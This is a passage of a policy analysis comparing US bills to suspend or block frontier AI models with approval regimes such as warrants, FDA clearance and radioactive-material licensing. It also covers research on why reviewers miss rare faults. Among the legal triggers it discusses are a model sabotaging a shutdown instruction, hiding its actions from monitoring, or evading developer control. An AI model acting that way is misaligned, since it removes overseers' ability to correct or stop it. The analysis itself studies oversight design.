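The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

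The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk, so the disaster itself need not be close. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might qualify today. The definition also requires a "single incident", so a model that enabled 10,000 separate thefts of $1 million each would cause $10 billion in losses without meeting it.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. It could request a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another 30 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding.

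At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This burden of proof would be light, since the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Except for some constitutional claims, it could not review a provisional order unless a final one followed. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so a similar ban under this bill could start and end without ordinary court review. The Secretary would at least have to state the reasons and send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

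One weakness is that a developer may publish its safety report at the same time as it releases the model. The largest companies have an evaluator who might warn of a problem before then, but a smaller developer could release a powerful model before anyone at the Commerce Department knows about it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make companies keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary could give this order only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have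 to be proportionate, so the Secretary might order a company to disable one capability before shutting down the whole model.

These figures are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but they refer to harm that has already happened. Several of the triggers, however, require no harm. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the power as a response to catastrophic harm by a deployed model, which is narrower than Anadolu Agency's account of the bill.

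The bill covers companies that offer a model to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model has no customers and no revenue, so the bill might not cover a dangerous experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the company would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer.

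Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which counts against this view, although the sponsors introduced the bill after OpenAI had accepted responsibility.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. The table leaves it out because The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions the draft but gives none of its terms.

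| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, plus a licensed evaluator for the largest companies | Orders depend on incidents, not tests | The developer and registered evaluators |
| Who decides? | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What must the government show? | An imminent catastrophic risk | That a covered incident has occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold, from a listed cause |
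| Does release wait for a yes? | No | No | No |
| Does it cover training and internal use? | Yes, both | Apparently only models with outside customers | Use, but training is unclear |
| How long does a block last? | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Unclear | Unclear |
| What appeal is there? | Hearing, then court review of final orders | Petition to the same Secretary | A judge decides first, and the developer could presumably appeal |

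### Anthropic's draft

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The draft would require the Commerce Department to get a judge's approval before suspending a model, which is a kind of pre-authorisation that applies to the government.

Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess developers and their models. CNA reports that an evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. If officials agreed, they could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

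The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall short. The reported list of causes is also shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. It omits chemical weapons, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas would not obviously qualify.

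An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would thus have to clear several hurdles in turn. Let *n* be the chance that an evaluator or official notices the danger, *m* the chance that the danger meets the legal definition, given that someone has noticed it, and *j* the chance that the judge then agrees. The chance of stopping a dangerous model, *d* in the earlier formulas, is

*d* = *n* · *m* · *j*

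If *n* is 60%, *m* is 50% and *j* is 80%, the government would stop only 24% of dangerous models, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. Better testing raises *n*, but it doesn't help the government stop a model whose danger falls outside the definition.

Much also depends on how probable the catastrophe has to be. A model with a 5% chance of causing 10,000 deaths has an expected toll of 500, ten times the threshold. It would stay on sale if the judge had to find that the deaths will probably happen, but the judge could suspend it if proof of the 5% chance were enough. Press accounts of the draft don't settle which standard applies, and this may matter more than the $1 billion figure.

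Refusals would therefore be rare by design. Anthropic can reasonably argue that they should be rare, since suspending a model harms everyone who depends on it and officials can make mistakes. A very high approval rate under such a law would not be evidence that evaluators had been lax or that the models were safe.

It is hard to predict how judges would behave. The courts described earlier granted nearly everything the government asked for, but they heard only from the government. A developer could presumably oppose a suspension, and its engineers would know the model better than the department's lawyers.

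### Amodei's essay of 30 November

Six weeks after Politico's report, Dario Amodei published an essay asking for mandatory testing and for a government power to block both releases and internal deployment. His essay addresses internal deployment more clearly than the reported draft does. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by CNA said the draft was meant to let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". But the draft's ban on action by other agencies mentions development and internal use, so the drafters may have meant the judge's power to cover those too.

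The law should explicitly cover internal deployment because a company can use a model to hack, or to build a more capable successor, without selling it. But extending the power to block models to internal use would not make refusals common unless Congress also chose a lower standard of proof. If officials had to show that a billion-dollar catastrophe was imminent before blocking internal use, most of the worrying uses would go ahead.

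Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent evaluation, supports the FRONTIER Act but makes a similar criticism of it. It wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. As written, the bill requires a developer to answer its evaluator's recommendations within 14 days, but largely leaves later regulations to decide when a correction is compulsory. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, notes that developers would also have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, so the government would learn about many incidents it had no power to act on.

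### Developers as authors and paymasters

Anthropic has an interest in these rules. It lost two products for 18 days in June. Under its draft, the Commerce Department could not have caused that without persuading a judge, and no other agency could have suspended the products on its own.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* traces the draft's threshold to California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. California's law, however, is about transparency. A company can be expected to plan for a billion-dollar disaster with little burden on anyone, but a regulator that must prove one is imminent before acting may be unable to stop smaller harms. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more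 than other leading developers had done, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Critics also worry about who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but evaluators, like the auditors under the White House accord, would still depend on developers for future work.

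The FRONTIER Act has better protections against this. An evaluator must show independence from the industry to get a licence, and can lose it if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected. Officials can order another assessment to check the findings. However, the bill shields evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main deterrent against careless evaluation is the threat of losing the licence. A government that had licensed only two or three evaluators might hesitate to revoke a licence.

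### Does licensing protect large firms?

Opponents of licensing argue that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain, partly because of the fixed costs that Biber and Ruhl describe. If evaluators, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.4% of it on them, and a company with $50 million spends 40%. Waiting for approval also hurts a newcomer more, because an established company can keep selling its previous model. Officials may also learn what a safe model looks like from the companies they deal with most often, then expect other companies to copy them.

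The sponsors answer that the burden falls on the largest developers, as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, emphasises. This is mostly convincing, because a start-up with $50 million in revenue would need an annual audit only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and $20 million would be about 6% of its average annual AI spending.

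More importantly, none of these proposals makes a newcomer wait in a queue, so the objection is much stronger against the licensing ideas of 2023. It still applies here, though, because a start-up with a single product could fail during a 45-day suspension that a large company would survive.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that a mandatory kill switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. Detailed technical rules carry that risk. It seems less likely with a requirement that companies be able to turn off their own products, since a careful company would want that ability anyway.

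Open models raise a different problem because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a model as an online service, so it avoids requiring such a recall but leaves out purely downloadable models. A FRONTIER Act order could stop a developer from publishing weights. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade the order, but apparently not someone who had downloaded the weights independently. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for open models, but requiring it would heavily burden universities and small companies that depend on free models.

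### Free speech and political misuse

The Cato Institute raised free speech concerns about an earlier House draft, citing the unexplained June controls as one reason. Americans use chatbots to read, write and argue, and US courts are usually hostile to government orders that stop publication in advance. A broad power to block models could let officials suppress answers they dislike.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by requiring a catastrophic danger and by excluding information that is already public. The government could block a model for explaining how to spread a pathogen, but not for criticising the president. A developer could also immediately challenge the law itself in court as unconstitutional. The wording is less clear on whether a developer could immediately challenge a particular order, which it would need to do if the government had misused a lawful power.

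A statute could set a known procedure in place of the discretion that the Center for American Progress calls de facto licensing. The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal basis for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration might give another reason for a restriction, such as foreign access, as happened in June. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

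Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft does, protects better against favouritism. Approval could be quick, because federal judges can issue emergency orders within a day or so. But a judge with no technical staff would have to decide which experts to believe.

Both proposals would also limit the states. *Rep. Lori Trahan's office's Section-by-Section Summary (2026)* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's text goes further and appears to stop any state from requiring outside approval to train or release a model, if the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would not create pre-authorisation at the federal level either. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the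 power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Support in Congress for overriding state law has also been hard to win. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that did so before he persuaded Trahan.

### Progress in Congress

Amodei was still asking for a law on 30 November, which suggests none of these proposals had passed by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a secondary referral to the science committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said his AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December.

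Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In mid-October the Senate bill and Anthropic's text were still drafts, and Congress was out of session until after the November elections. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

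## What separates close review from routine approval

Under the bills in Congress, a release would go ahead unless an official intervened, while most older systems keep an activity on hold until the reviewer agrees. The table compares these systems, with the FRONTIER Act in the last row.

| Regime | Approvals and refusals | Who supplies the facts | If the reviewer is silent | Who argues against approval | Monitoring and revocation | What outsiders can read |
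|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah search warrants | 98% approved | Police | No search | Nobody | Defendants may challenge a search later | Very little |
| US surveillance court, 2025 | 61% approved unchanged, 1.2% refused | FBI and intelligence agencies | No surveillance | Outside lawyers, mainly on new legal questions | Justice Department checks a sample of files | Annual counts, redacted rulings |
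| EU live face recognition | Not known | Police | No authorisation, though urgent use may start first | Nobody | Police must stop and delete data after a refusal | Annual totals of decisions |
| EU real-world AI tests | Not known | Developer | Approval after 30 days, where national law allows | Nobody | Incident reports, surprise inspections | No required count of silent approvals |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | 84% cleared, 4% refused, 10% withdrawn or deleted | Company | No clearance | Nobody | Recalls, inspections | Clearances, but not refusals |
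| California driverless cars | Not known | Company, plus police notices since 2026 | No permit | City agencies, before the CPUC | Collision reports, immediate suspension | Permit holders, suspensions |
| Chinese generative AI | Successes only | Company, plus officials' own tests | No registration | Nobody | New self-assessment after updates, removal of apps | Registered services |
| US pathogen review, 2017 framework | Four projects, none approved unchanged | Scientists and their funder | Funding waits | Nobody | Conditions in the grant | Short summaries |
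| US radioactive material licences | Two of five planted applications approved | Applicant, plus site visits | No licence | Nobody | Revocation, tracking of larger quantities | Results of GAO's tests |
| AI companies' internal review | A few announced refusals, no total | The project's own team | Often unclear | A dissenting reviewer, in OpenAI's plan | Company can pause a run | Whatever the company announces |
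| US review of frontier models, 2026 | All three known cases ended in release | Developer, plus CAISI's tests | Developer may release | Nobody | Export controls | Almost nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not in force | Developer and licensed evaluators | Release goes ahead | The developer argues against a block | Orders lasting 45 or 90 days | Developers' safety reports |

Most of these systems require explicit approval, and few assign anyone to oppose the applicant. Neither feature can explain why the surveillance court changes more than a third of the requests it receives, while de Figueiredo and colleagues found that the median review in Utah takes three minutes. The systems differ more in which projects reach the reviewer, where the facts come from and what the reviewer can do afterwards.

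### A trigger that applicants can't avoid

Making reviewers stricter doesn't help with activities that never reach them. The pathogen group approved no project without changes, but the funding agency chose which projects it saw. EU police may be able to avoid the rule on live identification by searching the recording later. The US framework for frontier models leaves out open models.

Utah's record with search warrants shows that requiring approval for a wide range of activities isn't enough to ensure close review. Police usually need a warrant to search a house, so the requests do reach a judge, but the judge then has little time for each. An approval requirement probably works best if it covers every instance of a narrow category and if somebody other than the applicant or its sponsor checks a sample of the activities outside that category.

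### Facts from outside the application

The best evidence for any single condition comes from a test using fake companies, because the applications were alike and only the regulators' checks differed. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators leased three vacant sites, did not furnish them as businesses, and applied for licences to hold radioactive material. Two regulators refused after looking closely at the site. In the third case, an official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the business.

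All three offices were supposed to follow the same procedure. White (2016), writing for the NRC, explained that the office that granted the licence had skipped some of the required steps, while the two that refused had completed them all. Three applications are a small sample, but this is the closest any of the cases comes to a controlled comparison.

The 2007 test had supported the same conclusion, because the only regulator to stop a fake company was Maryland's, which required a site visit as part of a seven-month process, according to PBS News Hour (2007). In the 2009 test of ethics boards, the federal health department approved an invented company's written promise to follow the rules on human research. That approval would have let the company apply for federal money. Kutz testified that officials told GAO the department did not check whether such applications were factual.

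Outside facts don't help if the person deciding ignores them. CAISI staff appear to have tested Anthropic's model before the June export controls, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. A reviewer without outside facts can still have some effect, since the surveillance court found plenty to change in the applications themselves.

### Standards, time and expertise

A stated standard does not by itself make a review strict. Utah's judges apply the well-known test of probable cause, and the FDA reviews 510(k)s for "substantial equivalence", a test set out in its statute and guidance. Both approve most applications. What the standard demands seems to matter more. The FDA refuses De Novo requests, which it judges on their own merits, much more often than 510(k)s, though differences between the applications probably explain part of the gap.

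A known standard does protect applicants from arbitrary treatment, as Anthropic's experience without one in June 2026 suggests.

Time limits how good a review can be, as Utah's one-minute approvals show, but more time has diminishing returns. The FDA spends more than two months on an average 510(k) submission and still has little evidence to assess if the company tested its software only on stored scans.

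The evidence on expertise is more limited. Utah judges with law degrees approved fewer warrants than those without, and the two ethics boards that rejected GAO's fake device asked detailed medical questions. Skilled reviewers can also make their own mistakes, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it gave models internet access during a test.

### Opposition and independence

San Francisco's evidence against Cruise had little effect on the CPUC, which left the cars' technical safety to the DMV. Opponents therefore need a reviewer with the power, and preferably the duty, to answer their objections. They also need their own facts, which the outside lawyers in the surveillance court usually lack.

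People most often propose independence from the applicant as the condition for close review, but the cases support it less than one might expect. Utah judges approve police requests very quickly despite being independent of the police, while OpenAI's reviewers stopped GPT-6.1 Astra even though they work for the company. Independence probably matters most when the applicant has a lot to lose from a refusal, and a company's published record seldom shows when that is the case. The Paris police's approval of their own video software is the clearest example of what can go wrong without independence.

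A reviewer that is independent of the industry may still answer to government officials who want a model released or who have a quarrel with its developer. CAISI's independence from the government is weak, since the administration stopped it from publishing reports and has repeatedly replaced its director.

### Silence, later enforcement and publication

Silent approval ought to weaken a review, because officials can let a project through by doing nothing. It seems tolerable if the agency has enough staff to read every application and makes another decision before the product goes on sale, but it is much riskier when no later decision follows. The FDA uses a similar 30-day rule for the first human trials of a drug, and few people call its drug regulation lax.

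The case for enforceable conditions rests mainly on California. The DMV's review before approval missed the fault in Cruise's software, but the DMV later took the cars off the road by suspending the company's permits. Checks after approval can also fail. In an undercover operation that began in 2020, GAO used counterfeit licences made from images on the internet to place three orders for radioactive material, and two succeeded, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The third failed because someone recognised the forgery.

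An agency can know exactly where its system fails and still not fix it. In 2016 GAO recommended that sellers check such licences with the regulator, but the recommendation was still open years later. By March 2024 the NRC's commissioners had split two to two over a draft rule to strengthen security checks on applicants, so the rule did not go ahead.

Publishing decisions mainly helps outsiders tell a strict reviewer from a lax one. It may also improve the reviewing, but none of the cases tests this. The pathogen group was strict even though it kept its members' names secret, while California, which lists its permit holders publicly, approved Cruise.

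### Why people miss rare faults

Even a well-designed review can become less effective, because people who rarely find faults get worse at finding them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also stopped searching sooner on pictures without one. Wolfe's group later found the same pattern with realistic X-ray images of luggage.

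Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the images. No radiologist reported noticing an added image. Six of them later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, while the six missed 12% in the test session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers in the test session.

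| Searchers and targets | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, tools among other objects | 7% (in half of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Volunteers, weapons in luggage X-rays | 20% (in half of images) | 46% (in 2%) |
| Radiologists, cancers in mammograms | 12% (in half of images) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Players of a baggage-screening game, banned items | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

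The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe a real patient is at risk. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same effect in airport staff. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reported that detection improved in that set and stayed better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

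The game data in the last row come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players looked for 78 kinds of item, 30 of them extremely rare, and their performance depended on how often each kind appeared. A model reviewer who often finds small privacy faults might therefore keep catching those but miss the first sign of help with a pathogen.

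Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute the misses to drifting attention. Others think searchers stop too early, or require more evidence before reporting a target. The explanation matters in practice because rest and fewer files may help a reviewer stay attentive but would not necessarily reduce the evidence they require.

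### When rarity makes reviewers stricter

Other experiments found the opposite. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to judge 240 proposals as members of a research ethics board. Partway through, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some participants. Those participants began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have accepted at the start. The same drift appeared in a simpler task, judging whether dots were blue, even when the researchers paid people to stay consistent.

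Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tried to reconcile the two findings. When targets became rarer, people missed more of them if they learned after each search whether they had been right. Without that feedback, they missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. The rarer targets still appeared in 20% of searches, so the result may not hold when only one file in a hundred is bad.

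Few permit reviewers learn whether an approval was a mistake. If Cox is right, they should become too strict over time, and critics do complain that ethics boards have expanded their reach. But radiologists also work without immediate feedback, and they missed more cancers. The experiments support the claim that standards shift when bad cases become rare, although they don't show whether a particular office will become stricter or more lenient.

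Deterring bad applications can make the public safer even if reviewers then miss a larger share of the bad ones that remain. At the radiologists' miss rates, a reviewer would miss 12% of bad projects if half of 1,000 applications were bad, and so approve 60 of them. If only 1% were bad, the reviewer would miss 30% but approve just three. The public is much safer in the second case unless one of those three is catastrophic or applicants notice that the reviewer has become careless.

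### Workload, familiarity and blame

Workload can weaken scrutiny even in courts with experienced judges and two opposing parties. Bert Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) studied US appeals courts that received a flood of immigration cases after 2001. The courts began to find fewer problems in civil rulings, which had nothing to do with immigration. The same could happen at an AI regulator if a surge of simple applications reached the staff who also examine the dangerous ones.

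Repeated dealings with an applicant can make a reviewer more careful or more lenient. A judge who knows that an officer writes careless affidavits may read the next one more closely. But in a 1979 survey, some American judges said that magistrates should generally issue warrants because the police knew the facts best. A reviewer who depends on the applicant for future cooperation has a further reason to be lenient. CAISI depends on developers in this way because they give it access voluntarily.

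Then there is blame. Let *p* be the chance that an application is bad, *K* the blame a reviewer expects for approving a bad one, and *W* the blame for holding up a good one. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will refuse when *p* · *K* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *W*, or

*p* > *W* ÷ (*K* + *W*)

A reviewer faces a penalty *K* for approving something bad and a penalty *W* for refusing something good. If *K* is nine times *W*, the reviewer refuses anything with more than a 10% chance of being bad. If *W* is four times *K*, the reviewer refuses only when that chance exceeds 80%. Drug regulators are closer to the first position, because victims of a bad drug can be found and named. A judge reviewing warrant applications is closer to the second, because the officer knows about a refusal at once, while the person searched may never find out how long the judge spent on the file.

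Public pressure over delay seems to change behaviour. US federal courts publish lists of judges with motions that have been pending for more than six months. *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (2020) found that judges decided faster as the deadline approached and appeared to make more mistakes. A later analysis by Jonathan Petkun confirmed the faster decisions but found only mixed evidence of more mistakes.

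### Planted cases and other remedies

Simply making people slow down doesn't work very well. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets when searching images, including a compulsory delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of an image they had not looked at. Filming the searchers improved their performance overall, but they still did worse on rare targets than on common ones. Results conflict on whether adding a second reader helps.

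Planted targets have worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either in one block or scattered throughout, helped the students find more of the real targets. False alarms stayed rare, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of common targets increased them in an earlier experiment.

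When students looked for two different letters, they improved most on the one that appeared more often in the planted trials. A fake company with forged credentials might therefore make licensing staff better at spotting forgeries without helping them notice that a genuine scientist has understated a hazard. The gain seemed to come more from making targets feel common than from the feedback itself. If so, an agency would have to plant cases regularly, because one exercise every few years would hardly change what staff expect to see.

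Airports already test screeners in a similar way. In many countries, software projects an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test as soon as they detect it. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest auditing radiologists the same way, using planted mammograms.

Planting test cases is not always worthwhile. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Incentives may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, though rarity still had the stronger influence, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from motivation. An agency could apply this by crediting staff for well-supported objections,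 even if they delay a decision.

### Weak review and misdirected review

People often respond to complaints about an approval system by proposing to strengthen it. This is the right response if the reviewer lacks time, facts or authority, as in Utah, but it can make matters worse if the reviewer is already powerful and judges badly.

If five of 100 models are dangerous, a reviewer who stops 60% of dangerous and safe models alike will stop three dangerous ones and 57 safe ones. Raising the share to 80% would stop one more dangerous model and 19 more safe ones. The reviewer needs a better way to tell dangerous models from safe ones, which might come from a published standard, better tests or an appeal that exposes poor reasons. The export controls of June 2026 had this kind of weakness, because their terms did not match the reported flaw.

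Reviewers can also carefully check for the wrong danger. China's officials test chatbots thoroughly for forbidden political content, but adding staff or asking harder questions of the same kind would not reveal whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The CPUC likewise checked how passengers would call for help but left another agency to check how the cars drove. The only way to fix this is to change what reviewers have to look for.

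A high refusal rate is therefore no better proof of good review than a high approval rate. The drift that Levari and colleagues observed could lead an office to refuse many applications even when hardly any were bad.

### How much carries over to frontier models

Reviewers of frontier models can test the model itself, as CAISI does, which is a great advantage over most of the older cases. The best-supported condition for close review, having facts that don't come from the applicant, is therefore easier to meet here than in a surveillance court.

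Outside testing has less of an advantage if the testers don't know how to draw out the model's full ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If outside testers would find it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would find it only half the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 11%. The developer's staff know how they trained the model and where it surprised them, so testers need access to those staff and their records as well as to the model.

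Older approval systems can help only so much because AI develops quickly. A review as long as the FDA's 510(k) process for medical devices could take up much of a model's useful life, and updates then change what the reviewer approved. A short review with continuous monitoring and a tested power to suspend the model seems more practical than a long review alone. The exceptions are open models and dangerous experiments, where suspension may come too late.

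With so few developers, nobody could tell close review from routine approval by counting approvals. If a regulator approved all 12 models it saw in a year, its record would be statistically compatible with that of a reviewer who refuses as many as 22% of applications. The same few companies would also deal with the same officials year after year, which makes familiarity a greater danger than it is for a driving licence office.

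It is less clear that the rare-target effect carries over. In the experiments, people looked at hundreds of images for a few seconds or minutes each, while a model evaluation takes days or weeks. Testers might still come to expect a clean result. A developer could check by secretly training a model to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability and seeing whether testers find it.

### What the comparison can't settle

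Researchers and journalists study these systems partly because something went wrong in them, so the systems are not a fair sample of pre-authorisation. They also differ in many ways at once. The surveillance court has more time per case than Utah's judges, but it also has staff lawyers and repeat applicants, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these differences. No government has randomly assigned close and light review to compare the results.

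The outcomes of refused projects are missing too, so nobody can measure how often a strict reviewer is wrong to refuse. A drug that never reached the market harmed nobody, but it may have been a good drug. Planted applications could fill part of this gap if auditors included sound ones. GAO planted only bad applications, but Evans and colleagues also used 50 normal mammograms. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of these in ordinary work and 27% in the test session, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

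A large agency could learn much more by randomising small parts of its procedure. Utah could send a random tenth of warrant applications to a second judge, and the FDA could require fresh clinical data from a random sample of low-risk devices. A regulator of frontier models would receive too few applications for such a trial, so it would have to rely on experiments in other fields and on planted tests of its own staff.
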